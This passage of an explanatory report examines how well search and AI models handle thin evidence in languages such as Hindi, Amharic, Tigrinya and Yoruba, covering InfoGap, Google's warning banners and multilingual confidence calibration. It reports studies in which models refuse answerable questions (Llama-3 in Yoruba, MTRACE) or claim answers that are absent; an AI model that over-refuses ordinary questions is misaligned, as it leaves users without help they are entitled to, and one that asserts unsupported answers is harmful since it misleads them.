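2. An encoder turns every statement into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that statements with similar meanings have similar vectors even in different languages. For each statement in one article, the system finds the three closest in the other. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
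3. A language model judges whether the statement can follow from any of those three. If it can't, the system records a gap in the other article.

Suppose Chandanpura has a Hindi and an English article, each with three statements. The three closest matches for a given statement are then all the statements in the other article. The table shows the closest one.

| Statement | Closest statement in the other article | Does it follow? |
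|---|---|---|
| Hindi: The municipality dates from 1952. | English: The town has had a municipality since the 1950s. | No, the exact year is missing |
| Hindi: The weekly market is on Tuesday. | English: Market day is Tuesday. | Yes |
| Hindi: The town's water comes from a reservoir. | English: The railway station opened in 1911. | No |
| English: The town has had a municipality since the 1950s. | Hindi: The municipality dates from 1952. | Yes |
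| English: Market day is Tuesday. | Hindi: The weekly market is on Tuesday. | Yes |
| English: The railway station opened in 1911. | Hindi: The municipality dates from 1952. | No |

The English article lacks two of the three Hindi statements, and the Hindi article lacks one of the three English ones. The two results differ because a precise statement implies a vague one but not the reverse. In a long article, the system can also report a false gap if the matching statement came fourth and never reached the model.

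In a study with 21 people, Wang and colleagues tested WikiGap, a browser extension that uses InfoGap to show readers of English Wikipedia what the French, Russian and Chinese articles add. The extension displays up to ten facts per language in English translation, each labeled with its source language and linked to the original sentence. Disclosing the source language of each fact gives readers more information than a notice about the whole page would.

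A claim that appears in only one language may be false. One of the researchers' examples, attributed to the French article on Peking duck, is that the dish became a favourite of Empress Cixi in the 18th century, but Cixi was born in 1835. The mistake may have arisen in the French article or later, but the system presented it as knowledge missing from English.

Samir and colleagues built InfoGap for biographies in English, French and Russian. Wang and colleagues extended it to Chinese and to articles about food, and *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) uses a similar approach to add material to biographies. The encoder and the language model have plenty of text to learn from in all four languages. In Tigrinya, which has much less, a match they failed to recognise might look the same as a gap.

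An assistant could apply the method to the pages it retrieves and report, for example, that a Hindi page gives a fee and an English page doesn't. But the method needs text in both languages, so it can't help when the search finds no Hindi page.

Wikidata avoids the first step because its facts are already separate entries. Each item has names and descriptions in various languages, plus statements that computers can read. Chandanpura's entry might have a population but no name in Hindi, or a Hindi name but no information about its water supply. *Filling in the Blanks* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on what Wikidata lacks. Database searches found 19 relevant papers, and following citations added 26. The review found more evidence about gender gaps than about any other kind.

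The review covers only gaps that researchers have quantified, so a subject may be missing from it just because nobody has looked for a gap there. The reviewers also excluded one paper because it was not available in English.

### Health searches in Amharic and Tigrinya

Most people looking for practical information need more than an encyclopedia. *Into the Void* (Nigatu, Abdelkadir and colleagues, 2025) examines what people find when they search for health information in Amharic and Tigrinya. Amharic, a language of Ethiopia, has about 57.5 million speakers, and about 10 million people in Ethiopia and Eritrea speak Tigrinya. The researchers searched YouTube and TikTok, which many people now use as search engines, so their results don't describe ordinary web pages.

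The researchers chose 35 diseases and health conditions that are common in the two countries. Native speakers wrote questions about prevention, symptoms, treatment and cure, with two to four versions to allow for different spellings and names. The researchers searched YouTube for 219 questions in Amharic and 246 in Tigrinya and collected the top ten results for each. They also searched TikTok for the names of the conditions and collected 397 videos from the last three months of 2024.

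Some searches returned results in another language. An Amharic search for the symptoms of chlamydia brought up an Arabic video, and a Tigrinya search for the symptoms of measles brought up an Arabic video about gonorrhoea. Tigrinya searches about preventing HIV consistently returned videos in Amharic. The researchers show this mixing through examples and lists of prominent words, but give no percentage. They also ran no English searches for comparison, so the study can't show how much worse the results were than an English speaker's.

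They identify five reasons why results didn't match the question.

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| The language borrows the medical term | A search for "HPV" returned videos about computer viruses |
| Two medical terms look alike | The Amharic for anaemia, *dem manes*, returned videos about blood pressure, *dem bezat* |
| The subject is taboo | Amharic searches for a cure for syphilis returned Arabic and English videos |
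| The illness is serious or chronic | A search about breast cancer returned videos on foods that supposedly destroy the disease |
| Creators add popular but unrelated hashtags | A search about meningitis returned a video on curing the evil eye |

Confusing two Amharic words is a search failure, but the results on syphilis may mean that few people have made Amharic videos about it. Nigatu and colleagues attribute all five problems partly to a shortage of material in the two languages. However, they did not look independently for good videos that the platforms had failed to return, so their study cannot distinguish a lack of videos from a failure to find them.

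The number of results did not indicate coverage either. The YouTube searches had up to 4,650 result slots, which were filled by 1,560 different videos. Some repetition is natural when several questions differ only in spelling. But YouTube could fill a page for almost any question with loosely related videos, so an assistant that judged coverage by the number of results would have seen no problem.

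To assess quality, the researchers watched 50 of the most-viewed videos. Only two cited their sources. They could verify five of the creators as doctors, and neither platform had verified any of them as a provider of medical information. The lack of platform verification is weak evidence of poor quality, because YouTube's standard process for health professionals doesn't cover Ethiopia or Eritrea. A system that relied on the platform's badge would treat a good Ethiopian doctor like any other uploader.

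Researchers call a search topic with little or no reliable material a data void. Nigatu and colleagues add the term "data horizon" for the stage just before a data void, when results are losing relevance and reliability but nobody has yet tried to exploit the gap. A user at the data horizon still sees plenty of results, so a coverage statement such as "I found ten videos in Amharic" could be accurate and still give a false impression of the evidence.

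### Pages that add no evidence

Thousands of new pages in a language may add no information. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports volunteers' estimates that 40% to 60% of articles in four African-language Wikipedia editions were uncorrected machine translations. These estimates are informal, but if the true figure for an edition were 50%, its article count would be twice the number of articles that people had written or checked.

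Translated Wikipedia articles usually come from the English edition. Wight, Simulo and colleagues (2025), in *Translation Imbalances Between Wikipedia Language Editions*, expected the number of translations from each edition to reflect its size, but found only weak correlations. Editors translate from English far more often than the English edition's size or activity would predict. An assistant that finds an English article and translations of it in five other languages therefore has only one source.

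Translation also adds errors. Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a report by 404 Media, a technology news site, that Wikipedia editors found invented details in AI translations and restricted several contributors who were paid to produce them. Such errors are more dangerous in medicine. Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, classify the mistakes that a public translation system made with medical text in Amharic and Tigrinya, and warn that they could harm patients.

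Uncorrected translations distort most of the measures described above. They raise the number of articles, and the long ones can pass Wikimedia's quality test. In an InfoGap comparison, a Hindi article translated from English would seem to have few gaps. A mistranslated sentence would distort the comparison most, because it would match nothing in the English original and InfoGap would count it as a fact unique to Hindi.

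*Towards a “knowledge gap index” for Wikipedia* (2021) responded to the first draft of Wikimedia's taxonomy. It criticised the draft's reliance on metrics and raised the problem of outsiders filling small editions, such as the one in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. An index that rewards article counts gives outsiders a reason to add more articles. Wikimedia's working notes suggest remedies such as recording whether an article began as a translation or a bot's work, how many people have edited it, and whether its sources appear in other editions.

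Page counts also leave out what people know but have not put online. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion* estimates that mainstream devices, operating systems, browsers and applications lack support for more than 6,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages. Speakers of a language without a working keyboard or font will publish little in it.

Hindi, Amharic and Tigrinya all have keyboards and fonts, but technical support is not always enough. In *Understanding Challenges in Contributing to Wikipedia in Amharic, Tigrinya, and Afan Oromo*, Nigatu, Canny and Chasins suggest that online encyclopedias often lack good material in African languages partly because they are built around Western ways of preserving and sharing knowledge. Wikipedia, for example, expects published references, which may not exist for what an elder or a municipal clerk can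 explain in person.

### What a topic-by-topic measure would need

An assistant needs to know how well a language covers the question it is asked, so someone must first decide which questions to check. Search records are a good place to start. Abebe, Hill and colleagues used them in *Using Search Queries to Understand Health Information Needs in Africa* (2019) to study what people across the continent wanted to know about health, and found that the quality of the search results varied by topic. Such records miss people who have no internet access or who switched to English after searches in their own language failed.

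*Scope of Online Maternal Health Information in Kinyarwanda* (2025) comes closer to an inventory for one subject. The study collected text from web pages about pregnancy written in Kinyarwanda, which more than 99% of Rwandans speak. It then used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, to identify what the pages covered. The method can find only topics that are present, so discovering that no page explains high blood pressure in pregnancy, for example, would require comparing the results with a separate list of what expectant mothers need to know.

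The measure would also have to record which place each page concerns and when its information was current, and count an original and its translations and copies as one source. It would have to give some sources more weight than others, because the council resolution that sets the fee is better evidence of it than twenty property websites.

Interpreting an empty search requires two probabilities: *p*, that the text exists, and *r*, that the search would find it if it did. None of the measures above estimates them. Researchers could estimate both for connection fees by visiting a sample of towns. Suppose they go to 100 municipal offices in Uttar Pradesh and find a written Hindi fee schedule in 60. Of these 60 schedules, 24 are also online, and the assistant's search finds 18. Then *p* is 60/100, or 0.6, and *r* is 18/60, or 0.3.

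The search would find nothing for the other 82 towns. Of these, 40 (49%) have no written Hindi schedule, 36 (44%) have one only on paper, and 6 (7%) have one online that the search missed. With real figures like these, an assistant could tell the resident of Chandanpura that it had found no schedule online, but that about half of the towns where this happens have one at the municipal office.

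## Whether a system can tell that it has found too little

A survey of municipal offices would help an assistant interpret an empty search, but searches rarely come back empty. The resident of Chandanpura is more likely to get ten pages about water charges in other towns. The assistant can warn that its evidence is thin only if the language model, or a separate program that checks the pages first, recognises that none of them answers the question. If this detector misses most thin results, the resident will seldom get a warning when one is needed. Flagging too many sound results would also make the warnings unreliable.

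### Ten passages and no answer

Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, tested whether systems can tell that they have found too little, using the NoMIRACL dataset in 18 languages. Native-speaking annotators wrote questions after reading short Wikipedia extracts. A search system then retrieved up to ten passages for each question from that language's Wikipedia, and the annotators judged whether each passage was relevant. The dataset divides the questions into those with no relevant passage and those with at least one.

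One question in the first set is who won the 2022 Abel Prize, a mathematics award. The ten passages cover the prize's history, its committee and a Hungarian university with several laureates, but none includes the 2022 winner. The resident's pages about Lucknow would likewise be on the right subject but lack the answer.

Each model read the question and the passages and had to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". The researchers calculated two rates:

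hallucination rate = wrong "Yes" replies / all questions with no relevant passage

error rate = wrong "I don't know" replies / all questions with a relevant passage

"Hallucination" is a strong word for this, because the model only had to say that an answer was there, not make one up. Both rates are necessary, since a model that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates but is useless. Subtracting both rates from 100 gives a rough detection score, which is 0 for a model that always gives the same reply and 100 for a perfect one. The table adds this score to the results for Llama-3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024.

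| Language | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 30.0% | 26.8% | 43.2 |
| English | 19.2% | 41.6% | 39.2 |
| Chinese | 64.4% | 6.0% | 29.6 |
| Hindi | 14.4% | 56.8% | 28.8 |
| Swahili | 4.0% | 80.8% | 15.2 |
| Yoruba | 1.6% | 91.7% | 6.7 |
| Average of all 18 | 26.8% | 45.3% | 27.9 |

The model had its lowest hallucination rate in Yoruba because it replied "I don't know" to almost everything, including more than nine in ten of the questions that had a relevant passage. In Chinese it usually claimed to see an answer, so a Chinese speaker would get few warnings. A Hindi speaker would get many needless ones, even though the two languages have nearly the same detection score.

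Thakur and colleagues suggest that models hallucinated least in Swahili and Yoruba because searching a small Wikipedia returns obviously irrelevant passages. That may be part of the reason, but it can't explain why Llama-3 also rejected the relevant passages. The researchers cut every passage to its first 375 tokens, the word fragments a model reads. Models often need more tokens for the same text in less-resourced languages, so the cut may have removed some answers.

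GPT-4, which had the best balance of the 11 models, wrongly marked an answer as present for 35.5% of the questions without one, and Llama-2 did so for over 88%. These results are dated, since today's assistants run on much stronger models.

The results of an experiment that varied the instructions may be less out of date. With the original prompt, the model Mistral-7B had a hallucination rate of 40.0% and an error rate of 25.5%. Repeating the instructions after the passages raised the hallucination rate to 55.9% but cut the error rate to 10.3%. Asking for a step-by-step explanation lowered the hallucination rate to 30.3% but raised the error rate to 33.8%. The detection score was 34.5 with the original prompt, 33.8 with the repetition and 35.9 with the explanation. The prompts changed how readily the model said "I don't know", but hardly improved its ability to tell the two kinds of question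 apart. Extra training on NoMIRACL questions lowered the score for both models tested.

### Newer models and insufficient evidence

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) repeats the basic experiment with 12 language models, the largest of which, at 32 billion parameters, is still small by current standards. The models were told to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the 300 questions with insufficient documents. Some also refused questions with sufficient documents, at a rate of 29.7% in the worst case.

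An assistant can give more wrong answers with poor search results than with none. The same paper cites a 2025 test by Joren and colleagues in which the share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones. *MARO* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for Korean policy reports, cites other work in which adding search made models less likely to decline to answer unanswerable questions. If the same happens in Chandanpura, an assistant that finds a page about Lucknow could give a wrong fee instead of saying it doesn't know.

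The most extreme result comes from Assamese, a language of north-eastern India. According to *AssameseLM-E2B* (2026), versions of the general-purpose models Gemma, Llama and Qwen never declined to answer when they should have, and invented historical legends instead. The developers' own Assamese model declined correctly every time. But they were testing their own product against rivals, and it also scored perfectly on four other measures, which suggests that the test was narrow. Still, the contrast is some evidence that training in a less-resourced language can teach a model to decline.

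Other systems decline too often. *MTRACE* (2025) describes a system for searching French and English historical texts that refused all 10 questions its test labelled unanswerable, but also 18 of the 40 labelled answerable. The labels may be unfair to the system, though, because a question can be answerable in principle even when the evidence the system has retrieved is thin. For example, it refused a question in French about the consequences of the First World War because the passages it had retrieved didn't bring the different events together.

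In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), placing one unrelated English paragraph before a question made three small models abstain 81% to 99.8% of the time. The models apparently treated the question as a reading exercise and declined because the paragraph didn't contain the answer. An assistant with this fault could say it has no answer to a question it could easily have answered from memory.

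The balance between catching thin results and raising false alarms also varies by language, in ways that are hard to predict. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) reports a test of whether models notice that a mathematics problem has no solution. When the prompt encouraged them to abstain, Gemma-4-31B and two Qwen3 models flagged the unsolvable problems about equally often in English, French and Greek, but wrongly flagged more of the solvable ones in French and Greek than in English. With the ordinary prompt, however, the Qwen3 models caught more unsolvable problems and wrongly flagged fewer solvable ones in Greek than in English. Mathematics problems aren't searches, but the first result suggests that a developer who measured only how many thin results a detector catches could find no gap between Hindi and English and overlook a difference in false alarms.

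Some models are more cautious outside English. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), Qwen3.6 hedged on 70.1% of the Arabic questions it couldn't answer and 21.4% of the English ones. For Llama-3.1 the rates were 51.5% and 5.0%, while Gemma-4-12B almost never hedged in either language. Hedging more in Arabic is a good sign only if the model hedges less often on the Arabic questions it can answer, which Llama-3 did not do in Yoruba.

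All of these tests score each answer as a whole, but real questions often have several parts. The resident might ask what a connection costs and which documents to bring, when the search has found only the list of documents. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) scores each part separately. Once models were told to stay within the material, their main remaining failure was to answer the covered parts correctly and add a claim that the material didn't support. A detector that passes or fails the whole answer could miss this. It could also miss what researchers call partial abstention, where a model declines and then answers anyway, as in "I found no fee for Chandanpura, but it is 1,500 rupees."

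One way to detect thin evidence is to have the model write its answer and then judge from that answer whether the evidence was good enough. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* tests four such methods on invented news stories, which no model could have learned about in training. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of documents, the methods ranked the sufficient set higher only 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A small town council's recent decision is just as unfamiliar to a model as an invented story, so judging the documents before the model answers looks more promising for local questions. Joren and colleagues used a large language model as the judge, which adds a step to every search.

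Apart from OpenAI's older models in NoMIRACL, the models named in these tests are publicly downloadable, and most are far smaller than those behind the leading assistants. The nearest evidence on commercial products is the English false-premise test by Suzgun and colleagues. It is not yet known how well ChatGPT or Claude would recognise a thin result in Hindi.

### Google's notices about poor results

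Google has been making a similar judgement about its search results for years. In *Getting to great matches in Google Search* (2020), Elizabeth Tucker, a product director at the company, announced a message, launched in the United States, for searches where Google had found nothing that matched particularly well. Tucker wrote that either Google's systems had failed or the information wasn't on the web, but the message doesn't indicate which.

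In August 2022, Google added a notice for searches where its systems "don't have high confidence in the overall quality of the results available", but stressed that helpful information might still be there. Its wording, "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search", is almost the same as in the earlier message about relevance, which has "matches" instead of "results". Few users can have realised that the new notice was about reliability.

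In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) measured how often these notices appeared. They collected 1.4 million queries from links to search results that people had shared on social media, and ran each one on Google three times over 11 months.

| Notice | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few or no good matches | 14,121 | 13,406 | 18,593 |
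| Low quality | 301 | 221 | 0 |
| Results changing quickly | 2 | 2 | 10 |

About 1% of the queries produced a notice, nearly always the one about poor matches. Of the three notices, that one is the closest to a coverage statement, and it was still in use when the study ended. The increase in September 2024 came from a new version, which told users that their search "did not match any documents".

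The low-quality notices appeared for only about one query in 5,000, and they were inconsistent. In June 2024 the researchers reran the 301 queries that had produced a notice the previous October, repeating each one 73 times at intervals of roughly four hours. The notice appeared every time for 40 queries, intermittently for 90 and never for 166, while the other five returned no results. Changes in the search results explain part of this, since the notice was most consistent for queries whose results changed least. But the researchers couldn't find a rule that accounted for every case.

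Google's low-quality notices stopped appearing in August 2024. Williams (2025), in *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners*, reports checking on several computers in different American states and finding none. Google made no announcement, and Williams writes that the researchers don't know the reason. Better results probably don't explain the change, because many of the queries that used to trigger the notice still returned unreliable websites. Google also doesn't seem to have merged the notice into the one about poor matches. Its undated help page *Reliable results on Search* still describes the low-quality notice.

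Robertson and colleagues also trained a model to predict which results pages would carry a low-quality notice. Across the three rounds, it confidently flagged between 0.44% and 1.16% of pages. In the two rounds when Google was still using the notice, the model confidently flagged 29 and 58 times as many pages as Google had marked. The researchers think Google may have set a very cautious threshold because it considered an unnecessary notice worse than a missing one.

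The study can't show how the notices worked for searches in languages other than English. Language-detection software classified more than 1.2 million of the 1.4 million queries as English, and many of those it classified as French were English queries with French-looking names, such as that of Bill de Blasio, a former mayor of New York. The researchers also sent all the main searches from one location. It is unknown whether a Hindi search from Uttar Pradesh would bring up either notice.

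### When most warnings are wrong

Google's apparent caution makes more sense given how rarely the evidence is thin. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 local questions, and the evidence is thin for 1,000 of them. Its detector catches 80% of the thin cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It then gives 800 correct warnings and 900 false ones. More than half of its warnings are false, even though it classifies 8,900 of the 10,000 questions correctly.

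If *b* is the share of questions with thin evidence, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then:

share of warnings that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The next table keeps the same detector and changes only how common thin evidence is.

| Thin cases in 10,000 | Right warnings | Wrong warnings | Share of warnings that are right | Thin cases missed |
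|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 990 | 7% | 20 |
| 500 | 400 | 950 | 30% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 47% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 2,400 | 700 | 77% | 600 |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% | 1,000 |

The detector would give as many right warnings as wrong ones if one question in nine had thin evidence. If evidence were thin for 5% of local questions in English and 30% in Hindi, its warnings would be right 30% of the time in English and 77% of the time in Hindi. Nobody has measured how often evidence is thin in either language, and the comparison assumes that the detector works equally well in both.

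Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more thin cases. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers rest on thin evidence. If a detector caught all 1,000 but wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, 53% of its warnings would be right. If it caught 80% and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, 82% would be right. A detector with Llama-3's rates for Hindi in NoMIRACL would give 856 right warnings and 5,112 wrong ones. About 60% of answers would then carry a warning, and about one warning in seven would be right.

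The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figure of 29 to 58 times. In the researchers' evaluation, a quarter of the queries had a low-quality notice. Their best model caught 78% of those, and 92% of the queries it flagged did have a notice. Those rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of the queries without one. Across 1.4 million queries, that would be roughly 30,000 false alarms, against 301 real notices. The researchers used a stricter threshold for their estimate, but Google could still have had good reason to leave most of the flagged pages unmarked. A simple score for the reliability of the websites on each page supports the estimate, since it picked out a similar share, 0.63% to 0.83%. However, fewer than one in five of the pages that Google had marked scored that badly. Google probably did miss many poor results pages, but the multiple is too uncertain to show how many.

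A detector can be worth having even if most of its warnings are wrong, because thin evidence doesn't always mean an incorrect answer, and ample evidence doesn't guarantee a correct one. In the earlier example, with 800 right and 900 wrong warnings, if half of the answers with thin evidence are incorrect, compared with 5% of the others, then 26% of the answers with a warning are incorrect, and 6% of those without one. If a warning prevents four times as much harm on an incorrect answer as it causes on a correct one, the earlier rule for notices favors a warning when the chance that the answer is correct is below 80%. Answers with a warning are correct 74% of the time and those without one 94%, so this detector puts its warnings in the right places on average. If the two harms were equal, the threshold would be 50% and the warnings would do more harm than good.

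### What an assistant can report without a detector

An assistant can report what is in its search record without judging whether it has found enough. Software can identify the language of a full page much more reliably than that of a three-word query. A program could therefore use the record to produce a report such as "I searched in Hindi and English and opened six pages, four of them in English."

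An assistant should count the pages it opened rather than rely on the search engine's estimate of how many exist. Google estimated zero results for about 1% of the queries that Robertson and colleagues ran, but between 44% and 67% of the searches with a zero estimate, depending on the round, returned at least one result.

A system can't establish that evidence is thin from the number of sources it finds or the languages they are in. In a test by Park and colleagues, the local-language Wikipedia usually lacked the official answer page. They found that searching Wikipedias in several languages still raised the average score from 38.4 to 43.6 for Arabic questions and from 57.1 to 58.8 for Spanish ones, because other pages held relevant evidence. A rule that treated a missing local page as insufficient evidence would have flagged many questions that the system could answer.

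An assistant needs a detector, with all the errors described above, to say "These pages are not enough to answer your question." It can say "None of the six pages mentions Chandanpura" after only searching their text for the town's name in its various spellings. The search can miss a mention if a page uses a spelling that isn't on the list or names the town only in a scanned image. But the resident can then see, without a verdict on sufficiency, that six pages about other towns are a poor basis for a fee in Chandanpura.

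## Whether stated confidence can be trusted outside English

Supporters of confidence statements want an assistant to write "I am about 40% sure that the fee is 1,500 rupees" instead of commenting on the language of its sources. This works only if a percentage means the same thing in Hindi or Yoruba as in English. Researchers have tested this mostly with multiple-choice exam questions.

### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

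Suppose a model answers ten questions. Ranked from its most confident answer to its least, they are right (R) or wrong (W) in this order:

R R W R R W W R W R

Six of the ten are right. If the model states 60% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which answers to doubt. Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

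ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If the model's stated confidence instead drops one point per answer, from 99% on the first to 90% on the tenth, its average confidence is 94.5% and its accuracy is still 60%. With all ten answers in one bin, the ECE is the difference, 34.5 points.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the right one ranks higher in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 0.625. The model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer scores 0.5 despite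 perfect calibration. A model that gives every right answer 30% and every wrong answer 20% scores 1, although its ECE is 50 points.

A developer who wants the model to abstain when unsure can set a maximum error rate and let it answer only the top-ranked questions. The share of questions it can answer within that limit is its coverage.

| Answers given | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
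| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 10 | 4 | 40% |

At a permitted error rate of 20%, the model can answer five of the ten questions, compared with seven if its ranking were perfect. But a higher AUROC doesn't always mean more coverage. The order W R R R R R R W W W has an AUROC of 0.75, but at a permitted error rate of 10% the model couldn't answer any questions, because its most confident answer is wrong. The original order would allow two answers at that rate.

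### Sixteen African languages

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) measured all of this in English and 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Wolof. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option exam questions per language, professionally translated from English. Most results come from seven open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Grimbly excluded three models tuned for African languages because they did no better than guessing, even in English.

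The study used three confidence signals. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the letter of the option it chooses. Verbalised confidence is a percentage the model writes next to its answer. Self-consistency is the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the most common one. Only verbalised confidence resembles what an assistant would show the resident.

| Measure | English | African languages |
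|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 35% |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| AUROC, written percentage | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| ECE, token probability | 23 points | 43 points |
| ECE, written percentage | 23 points | 56 points |

The rows use slightly different sets of questions because the models sometimes failed to give a readable percentage, but the differences between the columns are far too large for that to explain. In the African languages, the written percentages were off by more than 50 percentage points, and an AUROC of 0.54 means they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

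Grimbly then asked what this would cost someone who wanted to use the models. Let a model make errors in Yoruba at the same rate as it does when it answers everything in English, and see how far down its ranking of Yoruba answers it can go:

coverage = largest share of answers, most confident first, with an error rate no higher than the model's English error rate

This calculation is the same as the one for the ten answers above, but uses the English error rate instead of 20%. Across the seven models and 16 languages, coverage was 7.6%, with a 95% interval of 5.1% to 10.4%. Swahili had the highest coverage, at about 20%, and most languages were below 10%. Low accuracy accounts for about half of the shortfall, since even a perfect ranking of the same answers would have given only 50.8%, and poor ranking accounts for the rest. If anything, 7.6% is too high, because the calculation picks each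 cut-off with the right answers already known.

Grimbly recalibrated confidence by fitting a curve for each language that converts a model's figure into a more realistic one, a method called Platt scaling. This cut the ECE for token probability in the African languages from 43 points to about 5, but coverage stayed at 7.5% because the curve keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. If the model in the ten-answer example gave figures from 65% down to 56% instead of 99% down to 90%, they would be much more realistic, but the third answer would still be wrong and the model could still answer only half of the questions.

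Calibrated percentages are still worth having. But when a model is this poor at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right, those percentages must stay close to its average accuracy in the language, and the user would see something like "about 35% sure" on answer after answer. That amounts to a general warning about using the language, which supporters of confidence statements wanted to avoid.

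### Whether the questions are simply harder

A question may be harder for a model when translated from English into Yoruba, and on hard questions in any language, a model's confidence may be a poor guide to whether its answers are right. Suppose a model gets 50 easy English questions right with 95% confidence, then answers 50 hard ones with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. Its AUROC is 0.86 over all 100 questions but 0.5 over the hard ones alone, because its confidence separates easy questions from hard ones but doesn't show which of the hard ones it got right.

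Something similar happened in the real data. Grimbly ranked the English questions by how often 5,226 other models had got them wrong, then kept just enough of the hardest ones to bring English accuracy down to the level for the African languages. The AUROC gap between English and the African languages almost disappeared. On the hardest tenth of the questions, English AUROC was 0.54, lower than the 0.60 for the African languages. Discarding right English answers at random until the accuracies matched left the gap unchanged, so the gap depends on which questions are included rather than on the number of right answers.

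Grimbly grouped the questions by their difficulty in English and compared the languages within each group. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on how the groups were formed and weighted. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every difficulty level, so the experiment can't show whether models judge their own answers worse in these languages or just find the questions harder.

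The distinction makes no difference to users, because the percentage is unreliable either way, but it matters to developers. If difficulty is the cause, making models more accurate should also make their stated confidence more reliable, and AUROC did rise with accuracy across the models and languages tested. But in the Qwen2.5 models, the accuracy gap between English and the African languages widened with size. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

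### One threshold for every language

Newer models do much better. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 leading open "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer to a question, for other software to act on. The models' AUROC was 0.889 in English, 0.853 in Tamil, and 0.867 on average across the 13 languages other than English. They are also far more accurate than Grimbly's models, and their accuracy was only 4.8 percentage points lower in Hindi than in English, and 7.8 points lower in Tamil.

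But the models' confidence fell by only about half as much as their accuracy. Du and colleagues set a threshold for each model so that the answers it accepted in English were 95% accurate. With the same threshold, accepted answers were 91.3% accurate in Hindi and 90.0% in Tamil, where the error rate was double that in English. Resetting the threshold with 200 labelled questions per language brought accuracy back to 94.7% on average. At 95% accuracy, though, the models could answer only 60% of the Tamil questions, compared with 85% of the English ones.

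The true gap is probably larger, because about a fifth of the non-English questions were translated by a language model, and these were easier than human translations of the same text. On a reading test, the models got 97.7% right with the machine translation and 94.1% with the human one. Models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points in Tamil, while all the others lost less than six, so English results alone are a poor guide to which models will do well in other languages.

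*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on 1,000 voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages. The models classified each request by what the user wanted. The system would act on a model's top choice if its probability was at least 0.9, and otherwise pass the request to a person. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly recognised a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic reply.

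That example is typical. Among requests that a model classified correctly in both languages, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average depending on the product. Overall, gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. Hindi was much closer to English in a smaller test of 150 requests, at 54% compared with 60%. In every language, at most 8.2% of the requests that passed were misclassified.

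Translating every request into English before classifying it reduced this gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. The share of Swahili requests that gpt-6-luna handled rose from 36% to 58%, but the error rate among them also rose, from 5.8% to 7.1%. When Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, aiming for a 5% error rate, the share of requests handled was still 6.7 to 13.7 points higher in English than in the average language after translation, compared with 17.3 to 18.9 points before.

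Most of the requests were originally written in English, which might have favoured English. But the gap was even wider, at 25 to 33 points, for requests that native speakers wrote in African languages and people then translated into English. Translation helps here because the models evidently understand English better. It would not help the resident of Chandanpura in the same way, because translating the question adds no evidence about the fee.

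The two studies found opposite problems. A fixed threshold let through too many errors in Tamil in one study and mostly held back correct answers in Swahili in the other. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports both problems in open models. Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, whereas Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. Users therefore can't correct for this by treating every confidence percentage given in Hindi as a little too high.

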